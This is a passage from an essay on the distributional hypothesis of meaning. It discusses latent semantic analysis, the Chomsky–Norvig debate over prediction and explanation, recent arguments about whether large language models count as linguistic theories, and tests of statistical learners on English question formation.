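| banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The cosine of "oculist" is now 0.57 with "eye-doctor", 0.06 with "lawyer" (because both charge fees), and 0 with "banana". This is the same ranking as Harris's, calculated without any information about what the words mean.

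Words can be related by distribution in two ways. "Oculist" and "eyes" are related because they occur in the same stretch of text, whereas "oculist" and "eye-doctor" are related because they have the same neighbours, even if no writer ever uses both. Researchers can find the first kind of pair by counting co-occurrences, and the second kind, whose members can replace one another in a sentence, by comparing rows of counts. Sahlgren traces this distinction to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure and argues that researchers have too often lumped the two together as "semantic similarity".

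### Latent semantic analysis

The best-known early large-scale test of the idea was latent semantic analysis. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, begin with a puzzle about how children learn words. American thirteen-year-olds learn about 10 to 15 words a day, mostly from reading. Studies suggest that children gain about one word for every 20 paragraphs they read, and thirteen-year-olds read fewer than 50 paragraphs a day, which accounts for fewer than three words. They must therefore be improving their knowledge of words they have not just read. Landauer and Dumais hypothesize that every passage slightly adjusts what a child knows about many words, through the connections between them.

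Their method starts with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each passage of text, in this case about 30,000 encyclopedia articles. It reweights the counts in the table, then applies singular value decomposition, a standard algebraic technique that re-expresses the table in terms of new dimensions, ordered by how much of the table's pattern each accounts for. The method keeps only the first 300 or so.

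The method can make indirect connections because it discards information. Suppose that some encyclopedia writers say "doctor" and others say "physician", and nobody uses both in one article. In the full table, no column has a nonzero entry for both words, so the cosine of their rows is zero. But articles of both kinds mention patients and hospitals. With only 300 dimensions to describe 30,000 articles, the method cannot give each article its own dimension, so it gives articles with similar vocabulary similar values. "Doctor" and "physician" therefore end up close together. Landauer and Dumais attribute most of what their model learned to such indirect inference, and report that it improved per paragraph of text at about the same rate as schoolchildren.

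They tested it on 80 synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, each of which gives a word and asks which of four others is closest in meaning. The model chose the option with the highest cosine. It scored 64.4%, while a large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries had averaged 64.5%. Guessing would give 25%. The result was striking because the program had no dictionary, grammar or information about word order. However, the test only requires choosing the nearest of four words, and much cruder methods can do well on it. A later program answered 59 of the 80 questions correctly, or about 74%, using only pointwise mutual information computed from AltaVista search counts of how often words appeared together.

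Later methods replaced the big table with prediction. Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until they are good at predicting a word's neighbours. The change was smaller than it looked, since one version of word2vec in effect compresses a table of pointwise mutual information, shifted by a constant, as Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014. The transformer made a bigger difference because its vectors change with the context, so each one represents a word as used in one passage rather than the word in general.

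### Evidence of meaning, or meaning itself

People who cite the distributional hypothesis may be making either of two claims. The weak thesis is that a word's distribution is evidence of its meaning, as a person's accent is evidence of where she grew up. The strong thesis is that a word's meaning consists in its distribution, so a complete description of the distribution would leave out nothing about the meaning. Latent semantic analysis is good evidence for the weak thesis but little evidence for or against the strong one, because distribution can indicate meaning without constituting it.

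Harris holds the weak thesis. He says that meaning "correlates" with distribution, and denies that anyone can fully define a meaning from contexts. Bar-Hillel rejected even the weak thesis, and the synonym tests show that he was wrong about it, though not about inference. Landauer and Dumais give two interpretations of their own result. The cautious one is the weak thesis, that the statistics of usage contain much of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions. The radical one is that their method resembles an important mechanism behind all human learning, but even this does not claim that meaning is nothing more than context. In *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis*, Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998) use the careful term "contextual-usage meaning" for what the method extracts.

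Sahlgren comes closest to the strong thesis. He argues that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the approach. By "linguistic meaning" he means, following Saussure, a word's difference from the other words of its language. The French "mouton" and the English "sheep" can refer to the same animals, but "mouton" also covers the meat, for which English has "mutton". That difference is internal to the two languages, and it shows up in the contexts of the words. Sahlgren leaves out the animals themselves, because connecting a word to them would require something outside language. His thesis is defensible on these terms, but it concedes to critics who care about reference that distributional representations don't connect words to things. The wider idea that a word's place among other words could be its meaning belongs to theories of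 conceptual role.

### Antonyms

"Hot" and "cold" are a problem for the strong thesis even without considering how words relate to the world. Someone who knows what either word means can tell them apart, but a method that compares contexts will place them close together, often closer than either is to a near-synonym, because both occur with "weather", "water", "soup", "drinks" and "days".

Sahlgren answers that similarity is a broad notion, and that linguists impose the division into synonyms, antonyms and so on in advance. People asked to rate how similar two words are do so quickly, without wanting an explanation, and agree closely with one another. This is a good reason to measure similarity, but it does not make similarity an account of meaning. "The soup is hot" entails "The soup is not cold", and a measure that treats "hot" and "cold" as near neighbours does not capture that entailment.

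A better defence is that cosine similarity discards much of the information in words' contexts. Harris had already noticed that synonyms behave differently in sentences that contain both, and so do opposites, which turn up in phrases such as "from hot to cold". In 2003 Dekang Lin and colleagues used patterns like "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" to separate incompatible words from synonyms among pairs with similar distributions. So text does contain evidence that words are opposites, but comparing words by overall similarity misses it.

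Entailment between single words raises a related problem. Every dog is an animal, but not every animal is a dog. Cosine similarity, like any symmetrical measure, cannot represent this one-way relation, because it gives "dog" and "animal" the same score in either order. Researchers have tried one-way measures, such as whether most contexts of "dog" are also contexts of "animal". Some such measure may work for many pairs of nouns, but it would still be an estimate from usage, so Bar-Hillel's worry about telling what must be true from what is usually true would remain.

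### Things that the text does not describe

Latent semantic analysis gives no meaning to a word that never occurs in the text, because the word has no row in the table. A word can also occur in text that never describes the thing it names. Suppose that "aardvark" appears only in lists of zoo animals. Its vector will lie near "tapir" and "anteater", which is correct and useful, but nothing in the text would distinguish an aardvark from any other animal in those lists. A child who has seen one at the zoo knows what it looks like. The example shows that contexts contain only the information writers put into them, and writers often leave out what they expect readers to have seen. It does not show that people have some special route to meaning, because a reader who had only the lists could not tell the animals apart either.

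Landauer and Dumais recognized that their table left out experience of the world, and suggested that one could add it. If the table had columns for pictures of scenes with and without rabbits, the same algebra could associate "rabbit" with the pictures that contain them. This is a reasonable extension of the method, and systems that learn from captioned images do something similar, but it gives up the claim that text is enough.

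### The newspaper and the matchbook

Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin, designed an experiment in 2000 to show that word vectors fail on new situations. They reasoned that a model built from past usage captures only which words have appeared together. People understand uses of objects that nobody has ever written about, because they know what the objects are like.

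The researchers wrote short stories in which a character needs something and has to improvise. In one, a man walking into a freezing wind has to cover his face but cannot afford a scarf. The last sentence came in three versions. He buys a ski mask, which is an ordinary thing to use, a newspaper, which is unusual but would work, or a matchbook, which would not work. People rated how sensible the last sentence was and how easily they could picture it. The researchers also used latent semantic analysis to measure how closely each ending was related to the rest of the story.

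People found the newspaper a sensible way to cover a cold face and the matchbook close to nonsense. Latent semantic analysis rated the ski mask as more closely related to the story, but scored the newspaper and the matchbook about the same, because neither has much to do with cold faces in ordinary text. In another experiment, which used new verbs made from nouns, people's judgments again depended on whether the objects in the story made the action possible. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that readers connect words to objects or to something like mental images of them, work out what one could do with those objects (their "affordances"), and check whether the actions fit together. They also made a stronger claim, that models whose symbols have no connection to perception or action cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations.

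Curt Burgess, whose Hyperspace Analogue to Language was also under attack, replied the same year. He argued that Glenberg and Robertson had treated a model of how people represent words as a complete theory of how people understand sentences. This is a good reply as far as the experiment goes. Latent semantic analysis represents a passage by adding up the vectors of its words, so "The newspaper covered his face" and "His face covered the newspaper" get identical representations. A method that ignores who did what to whom was unlikely to judge whether an action would work. Text does contain the relevant facts, since people write about unfolding newspapers and putting matchbooks in their pockets. The experiment shows only that one way of summarizing contexts loses those facts.

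In 2022, Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural language models that do take word order into account. Of the models they tried, only GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, rated the workable actions as more likely than the unworkable ones, and it accounted for about a third of the effect in people's judgments. The researchers concluded from the shortfall that people draw on something besides the statistics of language. They may be right, but GPT-3's partial success counts against Glenberg and Robertson's stronger conclusion, because on their account a model with no perception or action should have shown no effect.

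## Prediction and explanation: the 2011 exchange with Peter Norvig

A model could match people's judgments about newspapers and matchbooks exactly without explaining why people judge as they do. Chomsky's best-known recent remarks on statistical models are about this gap between prediction and explanation, although many readers read them as a complaint about meaning.

In May 2011 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology marked its 150th anniversary with a symposium called Brains, Minds and Machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky what he thought of the turn towards models that learn probabilities from huge amounts of data. Stephen Cass reported the answer in *Technology Review*, in a passage that Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011) reprints. That passage is the source of the phrase about researchers who don't try to understand "the meaning of that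 behavior". Cass's next sentence clarifies what Chomsky meant by "meaning". It compares these researchers to scientists who simulate the dance of a bee returning to its hive without trying to understand why the bee behaves that way. The version of Norvig's reply now online opens with the sentence containing that phrase but omits the bee comparison.

### Bees on film

The word "meaning" was Cass's, not Chomsky's. In Language Log's transcript, Chomsky says that statistical work on language has had some successes and many failures, and that every success he knows of combines statistics with some property of language.

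Chomsky's example is how a child finds the words in running speech, which has no reliable gaps between them. In 1955 he had assumed that probabilities would be enough to find the boundaries. The next sound is fairly predictable inside a word, but almost anything can follow the end of one. After "hap", "py" is a good guess, while "doctor" is one of thousands of possibilities after "happy". A learner could therefore put a word boundary wherever the probability drops. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It does much better with the constraint that each word has a single peak of stress, and better again when it takes account of how pitch and stress group words into phrases.

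Chomsky contrasts this with work that counts as successful because it approximates "unanalyzed data". If scientists filmed bees swarming and ran statistics on the films, he argues, they would predict the next swarm better than biologists who do experiments, but the biologists would not care because they are not trying to make that kind of prediction. Someone could likewise film the leaves blowing past an office window and predict what happens there next better than any physicist. Physicists instead study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which do not exist.

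Chomsky's complaint is therefore about explanation. It would apply equally to a statistical model of blowing leaves, which have no linguistic meaning, and to a language model that handled the meaning of every sentence perfectly, if nobody could explain how it did so.

Chomsky restated the point in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, an interview with Katz (2012). He said that with more data and better statistics, one can get a better approximation of the whole *Wall Street Journal* archive, "but you learn nothing about the language". He accepted that such work might be useful engineering.

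### Norvig's five claims

Norvig was then Google's director of research. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he reconstructs Chomsky's position as five claims:

- Success in engineering is irrelevant to science.
- Modelling linguistic facts accurately is "just butterfly collecting", because science looks for underlying principles.
- Statistical models are incomprehensible and give no insight.
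- They may simulate language accurately, but they do it in the wrong way.
- They provably cannot learn language, so language must be innate.

In reply to Chomsky's first objection, Norvig says that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. To the second, he says that science needs both facts and theories. On the third, he grants that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them, but says researchers can still learn from where a model fails and how it improves with more data.

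Norvig also disputes Chomsky's remark that this notion of success is new in the history of science. He looked through an issue of *Science*, an issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes, and judged all of the work to be more about accurate modelling than insight. He admits he may be biased. The survey is weak evidence anyway, because a paper that only reports a measurement usually relies on a theory that already explains why the measurement matters.

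Norvig's example of a spelling rule is more persuasive. It suggests that an appealing rule may be worse than no rule if nobody has checked it against data. "I before E except after C" gives the right order 75% of the time, while "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. The exception makes the rule less accurate because "cie" is almost three times as common as "cei" in a corpus of a trillion words, due to words like "science" and "species".

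Another of Norvig's examples supports Chomsky's view more than he intended. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with every other. The number of handshakes among n justices can be given by the formula n × (n − 1) / 2 or by a table listing the totals from 0 justices to nine, who exchange 36 handshakes. Norvig observes that the formula and the table describe the same function for every size the court can currently have, so a preference for the formula must rest on something else. But if Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula gives 45 and the table has no entry. The formula also explains the 36, since each of the nine justices shakes eight hands and dividing by two corrects for counting every handshake twice. Chomsky's complaint is that statistical models of language are like the table.

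The dispute is not over probability itself. Norvig points to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature, volume and number of molecules. The law gives insight because it leaves out where each molecule is. Chomsky likewise told Katz that there was "nothing wrong with probability theory".

Norvig takes the "two cultures" of his title from the statistician Leo Breiman. Researchers in the first culture assume a fairly simple mechanism and use data to estimate its parameters. Those in the second fit whatever complicated function predicts best and do not expect its form to resemble the process in nature. Norvig thinks Chomsky objects mostly to the second culture. The word-boundary example supports this reading, because Chomsky welcomes statistics there that work within a known property of words.

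### Understanding as inference

The fourth claim is the one that bears directly on meaning. As Norvig reconstructs it, the claim is that people map an inner semantic form to a syntactic tree and then turn the tree into a line of words, without using any probabilities, and that they do not choose the third word of a sentence by looking up its probability after the first two.

A speaker who says "She left the company in a strong position" builds one syntax tree if she means that the company was strong and another if she means that the woman was. The words are the same either way. The speaker doesn't need to work out which meaning is more likely, because she knows what she wants to say.

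Norvig accepts that this is a reasonable story about speaking. But a listener has only the words, often indistinctly heard, and must work out what the speaker most likely meant. That is a problem of probability, and Bayes' rule gives the solution:

P(meaning | words) = P(words | meaning) × P(meaning) / P(words)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the listener considers only the two meanings above and at first finds them equally likely, at 0.5 each. Somebody who means that the company was strong uses exactly these words 2 times in 100. Somebody who means that the woman was strong uses them only 5 times in 1,000, because "She was in a strong position when she left" is clearer. Then:

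- company strong: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0100
- woman strong: 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025

P(words) is the sum, 0.0125, so the probability that the speaker meant the company is 0.0100 / 0.0125 = 0.8.

If the listener has just heard that three rival firms had offered the woman a job, the starting probabilities might change to 0.1 for the company and 0.9 for the woman. The products become 0.0020 and 0.0045, and the probability that the speaker meant the company falls to 0.31. The listener should now choose the other meaning, even though the words are the same. P(words | meaning) also accounts for noise. On a bad telephone line, for example, it would include the chance that "fifteen" comes through as "fifty".

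The argument shows that probability has a place in understanding, but it assumes that the listener has a set of candidate meanings, a probability for each, and a probability of the words given each. A model of word strings alone supplies only P(words), the total of 0.0125. That total would be the same if the two products were swapped, so it doesn't show how much each meaning contributed. Norvig agrees that a model of word sequences cannot cover all of language, and he wants a probabilistic model that also covers syntax, semantics, context and discourse.

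The probabilities of the meanings also need a source. In a 2005 speech, reprinted in part on Language Log, the computational linguist Martin Kay argued that grammar supplies the possible readings, but that choosing between them depends on what would be reasonable to say or believe in the situation, which is not a linguistic question. Programs that choose by counting neighbouring words use those counts as a substitute for knowledge of the world, and Kay called the result an "ignorance model".

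Katz put a version of Norvig's argument to Chomsky in 2012, suggesting that probability could be the glue between noisy data and rich mental structures. Chomsky replied that people could use probability if it helped, but that the important question is what a biological system looks for in the noise. The retina does not copy the light that falls on it, and a newborn picks speech out of the surrounding noise. An ape, he said, can do roughly the same statistics but does not learn language.

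The reply is about how a child acquires a language. It doesn't address how an adult who already knows English chooses between two readings of a sentence. The two positions are compatible on this point, because a grammar could determine which readings a sentence has, and probabilities could help a listener choose among them.

### How scientists actually study bees

Mark Liberman, a linguist and former student of Chomsky's, knew something about bees and objected to the analogy. His Language Log post *Straw men and Bee Science* separates two arguments that Chomsky treats as one. The first is about the goals of science, where Chomsky prefers explanation to prediction. The second is about method, where he prefers contrived experiments to observing things in their natural state. Liberman agrees that explanation is the key motive of science, but he thinks Chomsky has the history of the method wrong.

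Karl von Frisch, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on bees, distrusted elaborate apparatus. When a distinguished scientist concluded from laboratory tests that bees were colour-blind, von Frisch, who had seen how bees respond to bright flowers, thought it more likely that the scientist was wrong. His student Martin Lindauer recorded what a single bee did over 25 days. In 2005, J. R. Riley and colleagues used radar to follow bees that had learned about a food source from another bee's dance. They tracked only 17 foragers because they had to glue a transponder to each one. Liberman suspects that they would have been delighted to track a million, and he notes that linguists now have data on that scale.

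This is a good answer on method, but Chomsky's point about goals still holds, because Riley's team recorded flights to learn how well bees turn the directions in a dance into a route. Someone who wanted only to predict the next swarm would not have needed to ask what the dance was for.

A reader of Liberman's post offered the best historical case for starting with a large body of observations. Johannes Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's records, and Newton later explained them by gravitation. Without the records, Newton would have had nothing to explain. But Kepler went beyond predicting where Mars would be and found short laws that someone could then try to explain.

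### Language models as theories

Large language models made the dispute more urgent because they predict text far better than anything available in 2011. Piantadosi (2023), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that they are genuine theories of language and that Chomsky, in his example of the filmed window, misunderstands what fitting a model to data achieves.

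He illustrates this with a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. She writes one equation that covers both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

She then finds the value of α that best fits her measurements. A value near 1 supports the first theory and a value near 0 supports the second, so fitting α compares the two theories. Piantadosi argues that training a neural network does the same thing across an enormous space of possible theories. He concedes that with billions of parameters it is hard to tell which theory the fitted values support.

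Kodner and colleagues reply that both of the physicist's candidates came from classical mechanics and are formulas she can understand. The fitting procedure is a tool for choosing between theories, not a theory itself. They add that neural networks can now predict the motion of three bodies under gravity, a problem with no usable general formula, yet nobody proposes replacing physics with these networks.

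They also use the older example of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe and predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles, called epicycles. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, his predictions were at first worse, so astronomers who cared only about prediction would have kept Ptolemy's system.

The objection to the gravity example is fair, but Kepler's case shows that a theory does not have to exist before the data. The language model lacks a result that people can read.

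A separate objection is that matching behaviour does not reveal the mechanism behind it. Two clocks can look identical from outside even if only one is digital, and a jet engine does not show how birds fly. Piantadosi replies in a postscript that scientific evidence is rarely that conclusive. Correctly predicting what a steam engine will do makes thermodynamics more credible, even though another theory might have made the same prediction.

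That is true, but by Bayes' rule, if two mechanisms make the observed behaviour equally probable, observing it doesn't change their relative probability. Fluent English is good evidence against theories that imply a machine like this could not produce it, but it does little to help us choose between two mechanisms that both could.

Milway, in *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, objects that good prediction could never refute Chomsky, who has long granted that a statistical model with enough data would predict better than any scientific theory. Chomsky's 2011 remarks support this, since his example of the filmed bees makes the same concession. But his 1957 argument about "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" did set a limit on what statistical models could do, and that limit did not hold.

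Piantadosi also argues that some systems may have no explanation simple enough for a person to grasp. Nobody expects a short theory of why a share has today's price, and language may be similar. He also thinks the explanations from Chomsky's side are shallow. Chomsky's recent work relies on an operation called merge, which combines two elements into one, and defends it as the simplest possible operation. Piantadosi replies that its defenders have not shown it to be simpler than the alternatives, and that nobody knows how a brain would implement such principles. He is right that a theory can be easy to understand and still be false, but the possibility that language has no simple explanation is a poor reason to stop looking for one.

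### From possible to actual explanations

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a position between these two camps in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025). *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in its 2026 volume, with commentaries by other researchers and a response. Futrell and Mahowald address the comparison with epicycles. Epicycles can approximate any path, so their success reveals nothing about planets. If neural networks can approximate any pattern, their success with language might be equally uninformative.

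Their main counterexample comes from vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons early in the visual system respond to edges. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that edge detectors also emerge in an artificial network that has to represent images accurately while keeping only a few of its units active. This may explain why brains have them, since neurons use energy when they fire. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the later layers of a network trained to recognize objects resembled later stages of visual processing in primates.

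These networks helped explain something because researchers could name the pressures responsible, such as a limit on active units, and ask what would develop without them. Researchers could not do this with the imagined films of bees. Futrell and Mahowald expect something similar to the networks' case for language, because they think a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so brains and machines will tend to arrive at the same ones. That is plausible, but predicting trillions of words may not be the same problem as the one a child solves.

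They are equally opposed to discarding linguistic theory. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined aliens who could predict everything people do from the physics of their atoms, but had no concept of belief or desire. The aliens would know that a clump of atoms was about to move towards a coffee shop, but not that a person wanted coffee. Similarly, a complete list of the calculations by which a network makes verbs agree would be hopelessly cumbersome without the concept of a grammatical subject. This supports Chomsky's 2011 point, because the aliens predict perfectly and still lack the explanation.

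Whether a predictive model explains anything also depends on the kind of explanation one wants. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show one way something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify what really produces it. Their example of a how-possibly explanation is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved a counter if too few of its neighbours, say under a third, were of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate blocks. This undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though the grid resembles no real city and the model does not explain why any city is segregated.

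Language models can do the same for claims that something is impossible or necessary. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on English-like text in which every verb stood next to its subject, so nothing like "The key to the cabinets is on the table" occurred. A network could have learned that a verb agrees with the nearest noun, which would give "The key to the cabinets are". The networks preferred "is", as people do. So a learner can learn the right rule without seeing a sentence that requires it, though the experiment does not show that children learn it the same way.

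Suzuki and Sugawara borrow two conditions for a how-actually explanation from the philosophy of neuroscience. First, the model must take in the same kind of input as people and predict a broad range of their behaviour. Second, its internal workings must correspond to the brain's, in the way that one person's brain can be mapped onto another's. They conclude that current language models meet neither condition. The models typically train on thousands of times more words than a child hears. Predictions of reading difficulty based on the models' word probabilities are also too low for sentences like "After the singer left the stage went dark", where readers at first take "the stage" to be the thing she left.

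Researchers dispute the evidence that language models process sentences as brains do. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that transformers predicted a large share of the brain's measurable response to sentences, and that even untrained ones did better than chance. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data in 2024 and traced much of this success to simple features such as sentence length and word position. If they are right, the scores are weak evidence of such a similarity, because a model using only the position of each word could achieve much of the same result.

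## Which meanings a sentence can and cannot have

Chomsky's 2011 complaint about the filmed bees was about explanation, but *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, which he co-wrote that year with Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, is about the meanings of sentences. He and his co-authors start from the fact that speakers know what a sentence can't mean as well as what it can. They argue that the statistical learners their critics had put forward did not acquire this knowledge, and that the usual tests could not have shown it even if the learners had.

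### Missing readings

English speakers understand "Can eagles that fly eat?" to mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" They never understand it to mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that is a sensible question. They connect "can" with "eat", even though "fly" is closer to "can".

"Darcy is easy to please" means that other people can easily please Darcy, and can't mean that Darcy finds it easy to please them. "Darcy is eager to please" means that Darcy wants to please other people, and can't mean that he wants them to please him. All four of these things could be true of the same man. "Ready" allows both patterns, so "The goose is ready to eat" can mean that the goose is ready to eat something or ready to be eaten.

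"The senator called the donor from Texas" can mean either that the donor is a Texan or that the senator made the call from Texas. It cannot mean that the senator is a Texan who called the donor, although "The senator from Texas called the donor" has that meaning.

A sentence can lack a reading even when that reading would be the more sensible one. "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" asks whether somebody kept a losing hiker walking in circles, and can't ask whether the hiker who was lost kept walking in circles. Pietroski (2012), in *‘I’ before ‘E’*, a blog post on the same argument, offers "Was the guest who fed waffles fed the parking meter?", which can only be about feeding somebody a parking meter. Norvig's listener weighs how likely each meaning is beforehand, but would still reject the sensible meaning, because the chance that a speaker of English would use these words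 to express it is close to zero.

Some defective strings still have a definite meaning. Speakers who would never say Chomsky's 1957 example "the child seems sleeping" understand it as "the child seems to be sleeping", and know that it doesn't mean "the child seems sleepy". A learner that merely rejected the string would not learn what it means.

### The right strings with the wrong meanings

Linguists say that a grammar weakly generates a set of word strings and strongly generates the structures behind those strings. The senator's two readings correspond to two structures:

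- [called [the donor from Texas]]
- [[called the donor] from Texas]

Suppose a miniature language has the nouns "senator" and "donor", the verb "called", and the phrase "from Texas", which may follow either noun or neither. That gives four possible subjects and four possible endings, so 16 sentences. Here are four grammars for it:

| Grammar | What a final "from Texas" can go with | Readings of "The senator called the donor from Texas" |
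|---|---|---|
| A | the donor | The donor is from Texas |
| B | the calling | The call came from Texas |
| C | the donor or the calling | Both of these, as in English |
| D | the donor, the calling or the senator | Both of these, and that the senator is from Texas |

All four grammars weakly generate the same 16 sentences, so testing which strings they accept would not distinguish them. Only C gives the senator sentence the readings it has in English.

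The argument against the statistical learners then goes like this:

1. Knowing a language includes knowing which interpretations a string lacks.
2. Researchers judged the statistical learners by whether they accepted the right strings, or preferred them to wrong ones.
3. A learner can accept the right strings and still give them the wrong meanings, or no meanings at all.
4. So success on those tests doesn't show that a learner has acquired what a speaker knows.

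The table establishes the third premise, and any English speaker can check the examples behind the first. The second premise is about particular experiments and does not cover later tests in which researchers ask large language models what a sentence means.

### From missing readings to innate constraints

Berwick and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that children are born with some of the constraints that rule readings out. This is a version of the poverty of the stimulus argument, which holds that learners end up knowing more than their experience could have taught them. Their model case is again a bee experiment, in which the biologists Dyer and Dickinson let novice honeybees forage only late on sunny afternoons. On their first overcast morning, the bees still found the food, and they danced to show other bees which way to fly relative to a sun that none of them could see. The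 morning sun is on the opposite side of the sky from where the novices had seen it, so their experience gave them no grounds for getting this right.

The linguistic case concerns how English forms questions. "Eagles can fly" becomes "Can eagles fly?" A child could describe this change by either of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Chomsky holds that children never seriously consider the first rule, because the rules of human languages refer to phrases and clauses, not word positions.

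Most discussions of the first-auxiliary rule use "The boy who is smiling is happy", which the rule turns into "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" English speakers reject that question. The rule also turns "Eagles that can fly eat" into "Can eagles that fly eat?", which is grammatical but is the question form of a different statement, "Eagles that fly can eat". A test that only looks for ungrammatical strings will catch the rule's error in the first example and miss it in the second.

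To explain the pattern, the four authors rely on merge, which can combine a phrase not only with another phrase but also with a copy of something already inside it. That gives

[can [[eagles that fly] [can eat]]]

Speakers pronounce the "can" at the front and interpret the silent one next to "eat". This account is attractive because it needs no special rule for moving words. But merge alone would also allow the "can" at the front to be a copy of one that started next to "fly". To exclude that, the authors add two principles: the verb that moves is the one structurally closest to the front, and nothing can move out of a relative clause inside a subject. They say the status of these principles is mostly an open question. These principles, more than merge, rule out the missing reading, so the account describes the constraint better than it explains it.

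### Swapping phrases

The paper then examines three kinds of statistical learner. Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud, inspired by Zellig Harris, designed one that learns by substitution. If two expressions can replace each other in one sentence, the program assumes they can replace each other in every sentence. From "the man died" and "the man who is hungry died", it concludes that "the man" and "the man who is hungry" are interchangeable. Once it treats "men" and "men who are tall" as interchangeable, it can go from "are men happy?" to "are men who are tall happy?" without having seen any question of that form. Its substitutions do not produce "are men who tall are happy?".

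Berwick and colleagues object that English phrases that appear in the same context are not always interchangeable. Given "eagles eat" and "eagles eat apples", Clark and Eyraud's program would treat "eat" and "eat apples" as interchangeable and so accept "eagles eat apples apples". Given "eagles fly" and "can eagles fly", it would accept "can can eagles fly". Clark and Eyraud had themselves written that the grammars learned from their toy examples "overgenerate radically".

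This objection is about strings, and would matter even to somebody with no interest in meaning. The other objection is that the program doesn't address interpretation. Substitution turns "Can eagles eat?" into "Can eagles that fly eat?" and treats "eagles that fly" as a unit, as the correct reading requires. But the program attaches no meaning to the result, so it can't represent that the sentence asks whether eagles that fly can eat, and can't be used to ask whether eagles that can fly eat.

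### Choosing a grammar by probability

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, asked whether a learner would conclude from ordinary speech that sentences consist of phrases inside phrases, without initially preferring that conclusion. They used what adults said to a child called Adam, and replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Eagles can fly" became "noun auxiliary verb". Removing ungrammatical and very complicated sentences left 21,671, with 2,336 distinct patterns.

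They then scored grammars by Bayes' rule, with a higher starting probability for simpler grammars. In logarithms one adds the starting probability to the probability that the grammar gives to the data, and the total closest to zero wins. These are some of the scores for grammars that the researchers wrote by hand:

| Grammar | Simplicity | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorized list of all 2,336 patterns | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
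| Any part of speech may follow any other | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Phrases that branch in one direction only | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Phrases nested freely inside phrases | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The list fits perfectly but is enormous, and the grammar that allows anything is tiny but fits badly. The last two grammars are closer in total. The one-directional grammar fits slightly better than the nested one, but it needs 169 rules rather than 120 because it can't use one description of a noun phrase wherever a noun phrase occurs. The nested grammar's total is better by 101, which makes it more probable by a factor of e¹⁰¹, a number with 44 digits.

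The nested grammar also accepted "Can eagles that are alive fly?", although Adam's data contained no question of that form, and it rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?". The one-directional grammar accepted neither.

When Perfors and colleagues scored every utterance instead of each distinct pattern once, one-directional grammars scored best. They recovered the original ranking with a model in which people sometimes repeat stored sentences and sometimes build new ones, but they could search that model's possibilities only approximately.

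Berwick and colleagues welcome the finding about nested phrases but say it answers a different question. A learner can know that sentences have phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. Perfors and colleagues had assumed that once learners have discovered phrases, any reasonable way of learning rules would produce rules that refer to phrases. The objection is correct, because their grammars contain no rule connecting a question with the corresponding statement and so could not test this assumption. Berwick and colleagues propose a fairer test, in which the learner would choose among grammars with both kinds of question rule, and say that nobody knows what the result would be.

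### Word pairs and a small neural network

Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen tried much simpler learners in 2005. They trained a bigram model on speech to children and tested it on 100 pairs of questions, each pair containing one grammatical and one ungrammatical question. The model gave the grammatical question the higher probability in 96 pairs.

Xuân-Nga Kam and colleagues investigated why, using a pair such as this:

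- Is the little boy who is crying hurt?
- Is the little boy who crying is hurt?

The words before "who" are the same, so a bigram model's choice depends on three factors for each question:

- grammatical: P(is | who) × P(crying | is) × P(hurt | crying)
- ungrammatical: P(crying | who) × P(is | crying) × P(hurt | is)

The grammatical question scores higher because "who is" is a very common pair. But the pair is common because adults often ask children questions like "Who is that?", where "who" is a question word. In the test sentences, "who" introduces a relative clause. English happens to spell the two words alike, as it does the two words spelled "that" in "that is mine" and "the box that is open".

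Kam and colleagues therefore wrote the relative words as "who-rel" and "that-rel", so that the model could no longer borrow evidence from the others. They also wrote their own 100 pairs, with more varied endings such as "for Paul's birthday" where Reali and Christiansen had mostly used a single adjective. Berwick and colleagues repeated these tests and ran the marked version on the original sentences too:

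| Test sentences | Relative "who" and "that" | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reali and Christiansen's | as spelled | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Reali and Christiansen's | marked apart | 69 | 16 | 15 |
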